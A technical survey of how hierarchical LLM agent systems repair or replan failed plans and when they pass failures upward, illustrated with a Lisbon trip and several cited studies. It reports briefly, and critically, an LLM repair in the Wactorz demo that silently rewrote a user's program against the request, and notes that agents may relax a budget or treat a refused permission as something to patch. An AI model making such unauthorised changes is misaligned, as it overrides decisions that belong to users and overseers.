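- LLM–Z3 is a full replanner. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements in one call, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds a new itinerary without trying to keep any of the old one.
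- IPyHOPPER repairs the decomposition tree and uses no language model.
- The local editor, adapted from a system called iTIMO, has a language model add, replace or delete items in the old itinerary. It gets two rounds of planning for one disruption and one more for each further disruption.

Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 had a valid repair. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to refuse. Another 200 cases combined two or three disruptions, and all had a valid repair. The replanner and the local editor each ran with three small, fast language models. In the table, a slot is one commitment, such as the hotel in a given city, and the last two columns cover only successful repairs.

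| Program and model | Single: repaired, of 375 | Single: correctly refused, of 125 | Compound: repaired, of 200 | Average edits, single / compound | Old slots kept, single / compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM–Z3, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 360 | 125 | 186 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 65% / 57% |
| LLM–Z3, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 338 | 85 | 171 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 65% / 57% |
| LLM–Z3, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 332 | 123 | 168 | 6.6 / 9.0 | 65% / 57% |
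| IPyHOPPER | 359 | 125 | 178 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 93% / 87% |
| Local editor, Gemini | 314 | 125 | 134 | 1.0 / 2.1 | 93% / 86% |
| Local editor, DeepSeek | 318 | 125 | 151 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 92% / 87% |
| Local editor, Qwen | 275 | 60 | 134 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 92% / 86% |

The best replanner and IPyHOPPER did about equally well on single disruptions, with 485 and 484 correct outcomes out of 500, but the replanner changed more of the plan. On the 346 cases that both repaired, it averaged 6.8 edits and IPyHOPPER averaged 1.0. On compound disruptions, the replanner did better than IPyHOPPER when it used Gemini, but repaired fewer cases when it used either of the other models.

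Refusals matter in a hierarchy because they give the level above a reason to reconsider the request. With DeepSeek, the replanner repaired 20 more itineraries than the local editor but missed 40 of the 125 conflicts, so the local editor had more correct outcomes overall. But all the conflicts were of the same kind, so a perfect score here does not mean that a program can recognise impossible trips in general.

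IPyHOPPER's median time on compound disruptions was 2.3 seconds, but 12 of the 200 cases hit the 300-second limit. Those 12 make up more than half of its 22 failures and account for 18 seconds of its 20-second average time. The local editor made few changes but used about 19,000 to 24,000 tokens on each single-disruption case, compared with roughly 900 to 1,400 for the replanner.

The researchers warn that the scope of repair only partly explains these differences. The programs also differed in the feedback they received, the replacements they could consider and the limits on their effort. IPyHOPPER could consider replacements only for the disrupted items, which largely explains its average of exactly one edit. Nothing in the replanner favoured the old hotel over any other valid hotel. The researchers define an ideal revision as the valid itinerary with the fewest edits, but none of the three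 programs searches for it. A replanner instructed to minimise changes might close much of the gap.

With Gemini, the local editor repaired 46 of 50 cases in which a flight and a hotel failed, but only 19 of 50 in which an attraction failed as well. The third disruption may not explain the whole drop, because the two groups used different itineraries. The disruptions were artificial, and in these cases they all happened before the trip began, so no program had to deal with a half-finished journey.

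### How far one broken action reaches

A cancelled flight can force several changes because later actions depend on earlier ones. The damage footprint consists of the broken actions and every later action that depends on them. In the small Lisbon plan, each action depends on the one before, so if the booking breaks, the footprint is booking, flying and checking in.

Tewari derives the expected size of the footprint from the dependencies in the plan. Let *r*(*a*) be the number of later actions that depend on action *a*, directly or through other actions. If *a* breaks, its footprint is 1 + *r*(*a*). When each of the *n* actions in the plan is equally likely to break, the average footprint is 1 plus the sum of all the *r*(*a*) divided by *n*. That sum counts every ordered pair of actions in which the later one depends on the earlier one. Calling the number of such pairs *R* gives

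expected footprint = 1 + *R*/*n*.

Suppose a plan has 12 actions in a single chain. 11 actions depend on the first, 10 on the second, and so on down to zero for the last, so *R* = 66 and the expected footprint is 1 + 66/12 = 6.5. If the same 12 actions form three separate chains of four, each chain contributes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 pairs, so *R* = 18 and the expected footprint is 1 + 18/12 = 2.5. On average, one broken action affects 54% of the plan with a single chain but only 21% of the plan with three. For any plan of *n* actions, the expected footprint ranges from 1, when the actions are all independent, to (*n* + 1)/2, when they form a single chain.

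The footprint measures what an agent has to recheck, which may be more than it has to change. The hotel booking depends on the flight, but it doesn't have to change if another flight arrives at the same time. When several actions break at once, their footprints can overlap, so adding up their sizes gives only an upper limit on how much the agent has to recheck.

Some damage also occurs outside the footprint. A more expensive flight may leave too little money for the hotel, even if the two bookings are in separate chains. Splitting a plan into parallel branches therefore offers less protection when the branches share a budget, as they do in the TravelPlanner tasks on which Li and colleagues found local repair so weak.

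### A price on changing the plan

Tewari, who works at an investment firm, uses the footprint in a theoretical model of when an agent should repair, replan or abandon a goal. The depth of the damage, *d*, is the footprint as a share of the *n* actions that remain. The agent compares three payoffs:

- repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − σ·δᵣ(*d*)·*n*
- replan: *V* − *c*ₚ − σ·δₚ·*n*
- abandon: *W*

Here *V* is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(*d*) is how much worse the repaired plan is. The two *c* terms are the costs of computing a repair and a new plan. The two δ terms are the amount of change per action, and σ is the stability price, which is what each unit of change costs whoever relies on the old plan. *W* is the value of the best alternative to carrying on. Tewari counts handing the problem to a person as one of these alternatives, so "abandon" also covers escalation.

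The model assumes that the agent knows how deep the damage goes. In the model, deeper damage means that repair takes more work, produces a worse result and changes more of the plan. With no damage, repair takes no work, loses no quality and changes nothing. Repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does. When the whole plan is broken, repair is no better than replanning, before counting the penalty for changing the plan.

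Under these assumptions, the repair payoff falls as damage deepens while the replanning payoff stays the same, so the two cross at most once. The agent should repair when the damage is shallower than the crossing point and replan when it is deeper. A higher stability price or a higher cost of replanning moves the crossing point deeper. If the stability price is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every depth. If even a fresh plan is worth less than *W*, the agent should never replan. It should repair as long as repair is worth more than *W*, and otherwise abandon the goal or escalate.

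When repair costs more than replanning in computing and lost quality combined, the stability price at which it becomes worthwhile anyway is

σ\* = [Δ(*d*) + *c*ᵣ(*d*) − *c*ₚ] / (*n*·[δₚ − δᵣ(*d*)]).

The stability price at which repair breaks even is the extra cost of repair divided by the amount of change it avoids. Tewari illustrates the model with invented costs of 3 units for a new plan, and 6 units of computing plus 8 of lost quality for repairing a completely broken plan. With these cost curves and no stability price, the agent should switch from repairing to replanning at a depth of about 0.32. An average break has a depth of 0.54 in the 12-action chain, so the agent should replan there. In the three shorter chains the depth is 0.21, so it should repair. It should also repair the 12-action chain if the stability price is about 0.38 or more.

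If new plans become free, that price rises to about 0.76. With no stability price, the crossing point falls to zero, and the agent should replan after every disturbance, however small. Tewari concludes that as language models make planning easier, the burden on others will be an agent's only reason to keep its plan. The one exception is when small repairs are also free, because the agent then loses nothing by making them.

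When changing a plan carries a penalty, only the part of the penalty that grows with the number of changes favours repair over replanning. Suppose a person has to approve the itinerary again after any change. If reading it takes ten minutes whether one item or nine have changed, repair and replanning both add the same ten minutes, so the reading time favours neither.

To find out how deep the damage goes, the agent has to check bookings or run a simulation. In the model, this is worth the effort only when the answer could change the decision. If the damage is almost always deep, the agent can replan without checking, provided a fresh plan is worth more than the alternative.

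Tewari extends the model to repeated disruptions. If every revision carries a penalty, the agent should sometimes keep a plan it would no longer choose, because the plan is not yet bad enough to justify a change. Each repair also adds "patch debt", a continuing penalty for working with a patched plan. Once that debt outweighs the savings from another repair, the agent should rebuild the plan. This assumes that patching makes a plan harder to work with, but Tewari notes that a repair that tidies the plan could make it easier.

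All of these results are deductions from a model. Tewari confirmed with computer simulations that they follow from the model's assumptions, but did not test them on working agents or fit the costs to data. At least one assumption, that the cost of repair starts near zero, looks doubtful for language models. In the travel study, the local editor used many times more tokens to fix one disruption than the replanner used to build a whole itinerary.

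### The argument for always replanning

As planning gets cheaper, it is tempting to skip repair altogether. The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A new plan costs almost nothing to produce.
2. A fresh plan is at least as good as a repaired one, because a planner that can choose any plan can also choose the repaired one.
3. The new plan will respect every constraint that the old plan respected.
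4. Nobody else loses anything when the plan changes.
5. Therefore, an agent should replan after every failure.

The travel study supports the claim about resources, at least for computing. LLM–Z3 produced most of its new itineraries in a few seconds with a single call to a small model. Bui and colleagues' results with household robots are evidence against the claim, since local repair needed fewer model calls. Nebel and Koehler's theorems don't guarantee an advantage for either repairing or replanning.

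In a hierarchy of separate agents, however, fixing a failed plan takes communication as well as computation. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments*, Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček (2012) accept that repair may save a single agent no time. They argue that in a team the amount of communication may matter much more, and that in some domains it could be prohibitive. They hypothesize that when agents have to coordinate to reach a shared goal, repairing a failed plan should take less communication than replanning from scratch.

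The Lisbon trip shows why this is plausible. If the transport agent swaps one flight for another with the same arrival time, it needs to contact only the booking worker. If the trip planner starts again, it has to send new instructions to the transport, lodging and meeting agents, and each of them may have to contact a supplier. These messages would be necessary even if planning took no computing. The saving should be smaller when agents rarely need to coordinate. Repair also needs some messages of its own. In the hierarchical repair system that Babli and colleagues describe, the managing agents need extra communication and computing to work out which other agents a failure has affected.

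The claim that a fresh plan is at least as good holds for a perfect planner. It is true by definition in Tewari's model, where *V* is the value of the best plan available. But real planners miss good plans. In the travel study, the replanner with Gemini matched or beat IPyHOPPER, but the other two replanners repaired fewer itineraries than IPyHOPPER on both single and compound disruptions.

Constraints are a bigger problem, because an HTN plan can contain obligations that come from the method the agent was partway through and appear nowhere in the original request. The toll already owed in Höller and colleagues' example is one such obligation, and the office hotel's 22:00 arrival rule is another. A language model that plans afresh from "get five people to a 09:00 meeting" may not rediscover that rule.

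The travel study could not detect this kind of loss, because every program received the traveller's full requirements and no journey had begun. Planning from scratch can respect such obligations if someone first records them as facts or goals. Ayan and colleagues did something similar when they gave SHOP extra methods to track completed work. Local repair can also lose obligations, as with the claim for unused fares.

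The argument is weakest where it assumes that no other agent is affected. In an example from Babli and colleagues, delivery agent A plans to drive a package to a city by van and has told delivery agent B that the van will be there at time 500. B needs the van for its next delivery, which is to a village that trucks cannot reach by road. A then loses its driver, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. A replacement driver can either take a truck from the depot or walk to the van and continue as promised.

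The truck plan replaces five actions with five others, so its distance from the old plan is 10. The van plan needs nine actions, and its distance is 14. A replanner and a repair program designed for stability both chose the truck. B then reaches the city, finds no van, and loses 368 units of time. The truck plan is more stable by this measure but did more harm, because the distance doesn't reflect which parts of the plan other agents are relying on. The example also violates one of Tewari's assumptions, since the repair that kept A's promise changed more actions than replanning did.

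Babli and colleagues therefore measure distance by the objects a plan uses, such as drivers and vehicles. Using the same van brings an action closer to the original, and using a different van brings it closer by a smaller amount. On this scale, where lower numbers are closer, the van plan scores 0.40 and the truck plan 0.57.

Babli and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of agents in simulated delivery, rover and robot-navigation problems. Compared with replanning and stability-based repair, their method caused fewer revisions when failures were avoidable and lost less time when they were not. Each of the three strategies ran on a different planning program, so the improvement may not come entirely from the choice of measure. The results still provide a multi-agent test, which Fox and colleagues' work lacked. According to Babli and colleagues, the claim that stable plans help agents work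 together had been an informal argument that nobody had tested in a community of agents.

The argument for always replanning works when nobody has acted on the plan. If the trip planner discovers the cancellation before it has shown the itinerary to anyone or paid for anything, it may as well start again. Deng and colleagues' research system is in a similar position when it rebuilds its task network, because it has no bookings to cancel.

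An agent can replan from scratch even after others have made commitments based on its plan, if it carries those commitments into the new problem. Babli and colleagues describe an earlier approach in which an agent publishes its plan before starting, and the other agents reply with the parts they want to rely on. If the plan fails, those parts become soft goals, which the planner tries to satisfy but can give up if necessary. The planner can then freely change the parts of the old plan that no other agent relies on.

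This works only if the agent knows who is relying on what. If nobody has told the transport agent that the client moved two other meetings to keep the morning free, it cannot judge how much a late arrival would matter.

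## Rules that pass a failure upward

An agent that cannot tell how much its repair would matter to others can use an escalation rule to decide when to stop and ask. The rule is a condition that the agent, or a program watching it, checks after a failure. If the condition holds, local repair ends and the decision moves to the next level up. The condition may depend on which options remain, how often the agent has failed, the kind of failure, or a language model's judgment.

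### When no plan is left

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent passes a failure up when it runs out of plans. The agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. Its programmer writes a library of plans, each with a condition for its use, much like the methods of an HTN planner. But a BDI agent usually picks a plan for a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, so it may have already carried out part of a plan when the plan fails.

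Suppose the library offers a set *P* of plans for a goal, and the agent has already tried the plans in *T*. The agent can handle a failure locally as long as some plan in *P* \ *T* has a condition that holds now. Otherwise the goal fails, the plan that called for it fails too, and the agent applies the same test one level up. IPyHOPPER moves up its tree in the same order, but in simulation.

Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, designed a programming language around the way goals behave under this kind of failure handling, which they call typical of BDI systems. In a 2011 paper, *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning*, they argue that agents need such failure handling to be adequately committed to their goals. An agent that dropped a goal when its first plan failed would show little commitment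 to it. They also want agents to look ahead before choosing a plan, because one that fails halfway can make the alternatives unworkable. For example, if the first plan buys non-refundable seats, the agent may no longer be able to afford the second.

Some BDI languages let the programmer decide what happens when a goal fails. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge describe how this works in Jason. A failed goal raises an event, and the programmer can write a plan that responds to it, for instance by cancelling a booking or notifying somebody. If the goal has no such plan, the failure moves up to the goal above. If none of the goals above has one either, the agent drops the whole task.

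### When the restarts run out

Erlang is a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, and OTP is its standard set of libraries. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, some of which are supervisors. *OTP Design Principles* describes a supervisor's basic job as keeping its child processes alive by restarting them when necessary. A restart returns a process to a known state. This clears temporary faults, but permanent ones recur, so a supervisor also needs a rule for when to give up.

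Erlang/OTP's official guide, *Supervisor Behaviour*, describes two settings that determine when a supervisor passes a failure upward. The intensity is the number of restarts the supervisor allows within the period, which is measured in seconds. If another restart would exceed that limit, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. The supervisor above it can then restart the whole branch or, if it has reached its own limit, shut down as well.

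One advantage of this rule for language-model agents is that the worker doesn't have to recognise or admit that it is stuck. But the rule can still allow too many restarts. Suppose three supervisors sit one above another and each allows three restarts. The lowest gives up after the worker's fourth crash, the middle one after the lowest has given up four times, and the top one after the middle one has given up four times. If all of this happens quickly enough, a worker with a permanent fault runs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times before the system stops. If the limit is three restarts in five seconds, a worker that takes two minutes to fail never reaches it, so its supervisor restarts it forever.

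Even when the limit works, the level above gets very little information. The supervisor exits with the reason "shutdown" whatever went wrong with the worker, and the details go to a log.

Uwejan and Dogdu (2026), in *Supervision Without Blocking*, found that copies of this design can lose track of failures. They audited their own framework, read the source code of three others, and catalogued 24 kinds of defect. A real OTP supervisor finishes handling one death before it reads the next message. Eight of the defects came from trying to get that consistency from a supervisor that does several things at once. In one, somebody orders a worker to stop while the notice of its crash is still in a queue, and the framework records the crash as a deliberate stop, so it doesn't count towards the restart limit.

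*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) applies the restart limit to language-model agents. Restarting such an agent has the added benefit of discarding the conversation in which it became confused. The new worker receives the last accepted checkpoint, outside evidence about the error and a narrower task. Zhu also sorts failures before counting them. A transient failure, such as a timeout, may be worth retrying. A deterministic one, such as a refused permission, goes up immediately because the same route would fail again. A systemic one affects several groups of agents and trips a circuit breaker, which halts work across the organisation. Zhu has built a prototype but tested it only on small samples.

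Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026) set no limit on restarts in *Wactorz*, a system whose agents are written by a language model and control devices such as lamps and cameras for months at a time. When an agent keeps crashing, the supervisor waits longer before each restart, up to an hour. They reason that outages usually end, and that an agent stopped for good would stay down until someone noticed. If an agent's code doesn't compile, the system reports the error to the user instead of restarting the agent.

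### Fixed order, or a model's choice

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes that when a step fails, the system should first retry it, then patch its settings, and only then request a new plan. A counter for each step records which stage it has reached, and the software rejects any request that skips a stage. Wei examined 70 open-source agent projects and found that those built as a simple loop commonly had no formal limit on recovery. An agent could repeat a hopeless approach indefinitely or discard a good plan because of a passing network error. The fixed order is meant to prevent both. Each step also has a time limit τ and is allowed *b* retries, so it can run for at most τ(*b* + 1) in any one version of the plan.

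Wei's proposal is a design without an implementation or experiments, and two of its details look doubtful. Wei hides the failure history from the agent doing the work, to stop old errors from influencing later steps. A retry therefore begins without information about what went wrong, whereas Zhu gives the restarted worker the evidence. Wei also lists "auth error" among the failures to patch locally. That makes sense for an expired login, but a refused permission may be a deliberate limit.

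In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, Kawabe and Takano (2026) let a language model decide where each failure should go. In their planner for household robots, a top agent splits up the instruction, agents for each type of robot share out the subtasks, and an agent for each robot writes a formal planning problem for a classical planner to solve. If the result fails, the agent that wrote the problem answers "self" to revise its own work or "parent" to pass the same question to the agent above. This continues until an agent answers "self" or the question reaches the top agent, which has to revise its work whatever it answers. The system then rewrites the agents' prompts and tries again, for up to five rounds.

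With GPT-4o, the planner completed 95% of tasks made of loosely connected parts, 84% of tasks with causal dependencies and 60% of vaguely worded ones. The best earlier system completed 93%, 77% and 45%. Removing the hierarchy cut the overall success rate from 84% to 25%, and removing the prompt rewriting cut it to 47%. Kawabe and Takano did not compare the self-or-parent choice with a simpler rule, such as always answering "self", so we can't tell from these figures whether the model chose well.

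*RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReCAP, a method in which a model writes a list of subtasks and attempts the first one. Control then returns to the parent task whether the subtask succeeded or failed, and the model revises the rest of the parent's list. All the levels share one running conversation, so the "parent" is the same model working at a higher level of the plan.

In a cooking simulator, GPT-4o completed 70% of recipes with ReCAP and 38% with ReAct, which works through a task step by step in a single history. When ReAct tried to cut an onion on a board that already held lettuce, it stacked and unstacked the onion endlessly. With ReCAP, the model went back to its plan and moved the lettuce first. Showing the parent its earlier reasoning on return seems to matter. On one recipe, success fell from 80% to 55% when Zhang and colleagues left that reasoning out. Going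 back so often is expensive. On a set of 134 shorter household tasks, ReCAP cost $118 and had a 91% success rate, while ReAct cost $38 and had an 84% success rate.

### The Lisbon cases under each rule

In case A, another flight fits every limit. In case B, the only flight lands at 11:00, and only the trip planner can move the meeting. In case C, every option breaks a limit that only the person can change.

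| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass up when no plan is left | Works if the library has a plan for rebooking | Works if the plans' conditions include the 09:00 deadline; otherwise the agent books the late flight and reports success | The whole task fails, and nobody asks the person unless a plan provides for it |
| Pass up after too many restarts | Works if the worker's job is to find any suitable flight, but not if its instructions name the cancelled one | Several useless restarts, then a report that transport has shut down, without the reason | More useless restarts at each level, then the whole system stops, unless a person is at the top of the chain |
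| Retry, patch, replan | One useless retry, then a patch changes the flight | The planner hears of the problem only after a retry and a patch have failed | A new plan cannot help, because no agent may change the limits |
| "Self" or "parent" | "Self" is right | "Parent" is right, but the agent may not know that the meeting can move | The top agent has no parent, so it keeps revising until the rounds run out |
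| Always return to the parent | Works, at the cost of a review after every step | Works once control reaches the trip as a whole | The model may relax the budget itself, since no separate agent guards it |

Case C is the hardest because none of these rules brings in the person unless a designer provides for it. Zhu does this for the restart limit by putting a human at the top of the supervision chain, so repeated failures can reach someone who can change the budget. Wei allows a step to wait for a human answer, but the system cancels the step if nobody answers within a time limit. A person on a four-hour flight could land to find that the agents have cancelled the hotel search.

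In case B, most of the rules can eventually pass the failure up to the trip planner. They differ in how much time they waste first and in whether the trip planner learns that an 11:00 flight exists. Without that detail, it has no reason to consider moving the meeting.

### Telling the rest of the team

These rules send news of a failure up the hierarchy, but it must also reach the lodging and meeting agents. Philosophers and computer scientists studied the duty to tell others about a failure well before language-model agents existed. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy, whose drivers have decided to do something together, with ordinary traffic, whose drivers coordinate through signals and rules but are not a team.

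In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) imagine two drivers, A and B. A leads until B knows the way home, and each intends to play their part as long as the other does. If A privately concludes that the goal is impossible, A will give it up, as a rational agent does. A may then drive off, since nothing in A's intention requires A to tell B.

Levesque and colleagues propose a joint commitment, in which the members of a team stay committed to a goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. Mutual belief means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. A member who privately discovers that the goal is impossible can stop pursuing it, but takes on the goal of making this mutually believed. The duty to communicate therefore follows from the commitment, which they consider an important consequence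 of their theory.

In case B, as soon as the transport agent found that nobody could reach Lisbon by 09:00, it would have to report this, however many retries it had left. Someone, probably the trip planner, would also have to tell the lodging and meeting agents. The duty to report also covers good news and changes of mind. If the client cancels the meeting, someone has to tell the transport agent to stop looking for flights.

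If a language-model worker finds nothing within its own limits and announces "impossible" to everyone, the lodging agent may cancel rooms that the group would still need if the person raised the budget. It would do better to report that no flight fits under 6,000 euros and ask the others to hold their payments until somebody decides whether to raise the budget. These agents also have no joint commitment unless a designer gives them one, so the duty to report failure has to be part of their instructions or of the software that connects them. They can't reach full mutual belief when messages can go missing, because whoever sends the last acknowledgement can't know that it arrived. In practice, a designer would probably settle for one acknowledgement from each agent.

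### Whether to exhaust the lower level first

Several of these rules require the lower level to try all its options before reporting a failure to the level above. Their defenders can argue that a low-level fix takes fewer resources than a change of plan, that its effects stay inside one branch, and that a failed attempt wastes little. Wei defends the fixed order on similar grounds, since it starts with the least disruptive action and leaves replanning, the most resource-intensive and least predictable, until last. Some evidence supports this. Bui and colleagues' household robots recovered with fewer model calls when they repaired locally. Aghzal and colleagues found that web agents struggled most with low-level execution, so the bottom of the hierarchy is a sensible place to look first.

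A retry uses few resources when one worker has a temporary fault, but retries from many workers may prolong an outage. Suppose 300 workers depend on the same airline service and it goes down. If each makes one attempt and three retries, the service receives 1,200 requests while it is recovering. No worker can detect this problem because each sees only its own failure. A supervisor that receives several similar reports within a minute can infer that they have one cause and pause all the workers, as Zhu's circuit breaker does. Longer waits between restarts also help, although workers that failed together will try again together unless their waits vary.

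Restart limits can also turn a shared outage into a full shutdown. In a forum post, *Which conditions lead to complete crash of a Supervision tree?*, a programmer describes testing what happened to an application when the Redis server that carried its messages stopped. One process had no code to handle the disconnection message, so it kept crashing. The failures passed up through the nested supervisors until the whole application shut down.

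Low-level fixes can also have effects outside the worker that makes them. Suppose the booking worker pays for five seats and the airline's site times out. If the payment went through, a retry buys five more seats, and restarting the worker won't refund them. The worker should check whether the booking exists before it retries. Wei partly allows for this by classifying actions according to their side effects, so that an agent can repeat reads freely but has a smaller allowance for writes. Zhu goes further and ties authority to how reversible a change is and how much it affects. An agent can make routine, reversible changes under a standing policy, while changes that are hard to undo need a second approval or a person.

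A failure can also spread less visibly when an agent's repair exceeds its authority. An agent told to exhaust its options has a reason to accept any fix that works. In a demonstration of Wactorz, a user tested the system's error handling by asking for a counter that would divide by zero when it reached ten. The counter crashed as requested, and a language model rewrote its code without the division. The program recovered, but it no longer did what the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues comment that "a repair restores liveness, not intent". The repair affected only one small program, but it changed the request, which was the user's to change.

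A failed attempt uses time as well as computing. In case B, every hour the transport agent spends searching leaves the client with an hour less notice. Once the search has covered every flight, repeating it won't find an earlier one.

Trying the lower level first makes sense when the agent is allowed to make the change, can undo it, has some reason to expect a different result, and sees no sign that others are failing in the same way. An agent should check these conditions before it starts counting attempts. Case A meets all four conditions if the new fare is refundable. In case B, a completed search leaves no reason to expect a different result, so the transport agent should report the failure at once. In the remaining cases, the number of attempts to allow depends on how much an interruption would disrupt the level above.

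### Finding the level at fault

All of these rules start with the agent whose action failed, but that agent may have done nothing wrong. In an example from Kawabe and Takano, a robot has to put a tomato in a fridge and fails because the fridge is closed. The robot's subtask was fine, but the decomposition above it included no step for opening the door. The system added that step and gave it to a second robot, which then stood in front of the fridge and blocked the first. The task succeeded only after the instructions were changed again to tell the second robot to move away.

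Searching only upward from a failed action will find a bad decomposition directly above it but miss a fault in another branch. For example, if the transport agent passes on the wrong arrival date and the lodging agent then finds no free rooms, the lodging agent must pass the failure up to the trip planner, which must search down the transport branch to find the cause.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of the cause. A step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success, and the root cause is the earliest such step. This definition tends to place the cause higher in the hierarchy. If an orchestrator gives an unclear instruction, a worker reads it carelessly, and correcting either mistake would have saved the run, the orchestrator's step is the root cause because it came first.

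The program CHIEF takes the log of a failed run and divides it into subtasks. For each one, a language model describes what success should have looked like. CHIEF then works backwards through the subtasks that fell short, looks for the agents and steps responsible, and discards errors that the agents later corrected. When a run gets stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps issuing the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the worker if the planner suggests sensible changes and the worker still fails.

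Wang and colleagues tested CHIEF on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which human experts had marked the agent and step responsible. Without access to the correct answers to the tasks, CHIEF identified the right agent in 72% of the runs from a hand-built system and 69% of those from automatically designed systems. A language model given the whole log and asked directly did so in 48% and 60%. CHIEF identified the exact step in only 29% and 46% of runs. An escalation rule mostly depends on identifying the agent, since that usually determines the level of the hierarchy involved, but relying on CHIEF would still send more than a quarter of failures to the wrong agent. CHIEF also analyses runs that have already ended, and it assumes that each failure has one decisive cause, so it may miss failures that build up from many small mistakes.

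Song and Cai (2027), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, measured how misleading the most visible error can be. They built artificial networks of agent decisions, planted early errors that spread, and asked GPT-4o-mini to name the source. It succeeded 0.7% of the time when it saw only the decision with the largest error, and 24% of the time when it saw the whole network. It succeeded 50% of the time when it saw only the decisions chosen by their program, ReCore, which selects a small connected group that seems to be spreading the errors. The test's design makes the largest error a poor guide to the source, but a smaller test on 30 real runs from Who&When gave a similar result. In 80% of those runs, ReCore's selection contained the step that experts had marked, while the last error in the log was never that step. These figures are not comparable with CHIEF's, because ReCore could select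 several steps and CHIEF had to name one.

An orchestrator could use such a method to decide which part of a plan to reopen, but finding the fault doesn't determine which agent should make the decision. When the airline cancels the Lisbon flight, no agent has made a mistake, so there is no faulty step to find. The failure in case B should still go to the trip planner, because only the trip planner can move the meeting.

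## Weighing the cost of asking against the cost of being wrong

Some decisions belong to a higher level however likely the agent below is to get them right. In many others the agent is allowed to go ahead but may be mistaken. Suppose the booking worker finds five replacement seats with a partner airline and has to judge whether the group's original tickets will be valid on that flight. If they aren't, the group will pay an extra 1,000 euros at the airport. The worker could ask the trip planner to check, but the airline charges 150 euros to hold the seats in the meantime. (To keep the arithmetic short, the worker here reports straight to the trip planner, without the transport agent in between.)

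An escalation threshold reduces this choice to one number, the probability of success below which the agent should pass the decision up.

### The simplest threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *c*ₐ the cost of asking and *c*ₑ the cost of an error. If the agent asks, it pays *c*ₐ for certain. If it acts, it pays *c*ₑ with probability 1 − *p*, which averages (1 − *p*)*c*ₑ. Asking is better when

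*c*ₐ < (1 − *p*)*c*ₑ, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*ₐ/*c*ₑ.

For the booking worker, the threshold is 1 − 150/1,000 = 0.85. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.50 when an error costs twice as much as asking, 0.75 when an error costs four times as much, and 0.98 when an error costs fifty times as much.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, as long as the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. An agent that overestimates its chances by a constant amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. A booking worker that is 20 points too confident goes ahead whenever its true chance is above 0.65.

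The derivation also assumes that asking always produces the right answer. That holds by definition in the experiments, where the right answer is whatever a human decided, but a trip planner that is asked about fare rules can misread them too.

### When the level above can be wrong

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for a fallible superior. A junior agent can hand its task to a senior one, which succeeds with probability *q*. Handing over costs γ, a wrong final answer costs *L*, and the junior's own probability of success is *b*. When the junior has finished its work and only has to choose between answering and escalating, the expected costs are:

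- escalate: γ + (1 − *q*)*L*
- answer: (1 − *b*)*L*

Escalating costs less when *b* < *q* − γ/*L*. With a perfect superior, *q* is 1 and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

Suppose the trip planner judges such tickets correctly 90% of the time. The worker's threshold then falls from 0.85 to 0.75, because asking removes only part of the risk. The trip planner can ask the person, who is right 98% of the time but won't answer until tomorrow. Holding the seats overnight costs 400 euros.

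| | Worker, asking the trip planner | Trip planner, asking the person |
|---|---|---|
| Superior's success rate, *q* | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Cost of asking, γ | 150 euros | 400 euros |
| Threshold, *q* − γ/*L* | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Expected cost of going ahead at confidence 0.70 | 300 euros | 300 euros |
| Expected cost of asking | 250 euros | 420 euros |

At a confidence of 0.70, the worker should ask. If the trip planner looks into it and also arrives at 0.70, it should go ahead without asking the person, who would then never hear of a decision with a 30% chance of going wrong. That is the right outcome at these costs. A person who would object to it puts the cost of the error above 1,000 euros or the cost of the interruption below 400.

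The worker's figures leave out any escalation by the trip planner. If the trip planner can escalate too, the worker needs to know *W*, the expected cost of whatever happens after the worker asks. Its threshold then becomes 1 − (γ + *W*)/*L*.

Suppose the trip planner's 90% is an average, and it is 95% likely to be right in nine cases out of ten but only 45% likely in the tenth. If it always decides alone, *W* is 100 euros. If it can ask the person, it will do so in the tenth case, because asking costs 420 euros and deciding alone costs 550. *W* then drops to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 420 = 87 euros, and the worker's threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.763.

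The worker has to count both the higher success rate and the added expense. The trip planner's access to the person raises the final success rate to 95.3%, but a worker that counted only this would set its threshold at 0.803 and ask too often, since somebody still pays 400 euros in one case in ten. If the trip planner forwards every question, asking it costs 150 + 420 = 570 euros, and the worker's threshold falls to 0.43. The threshold would be 0.58 if the worker could ask the person directly for 400 euros, so a trip planner that forwards everything only adds expense.

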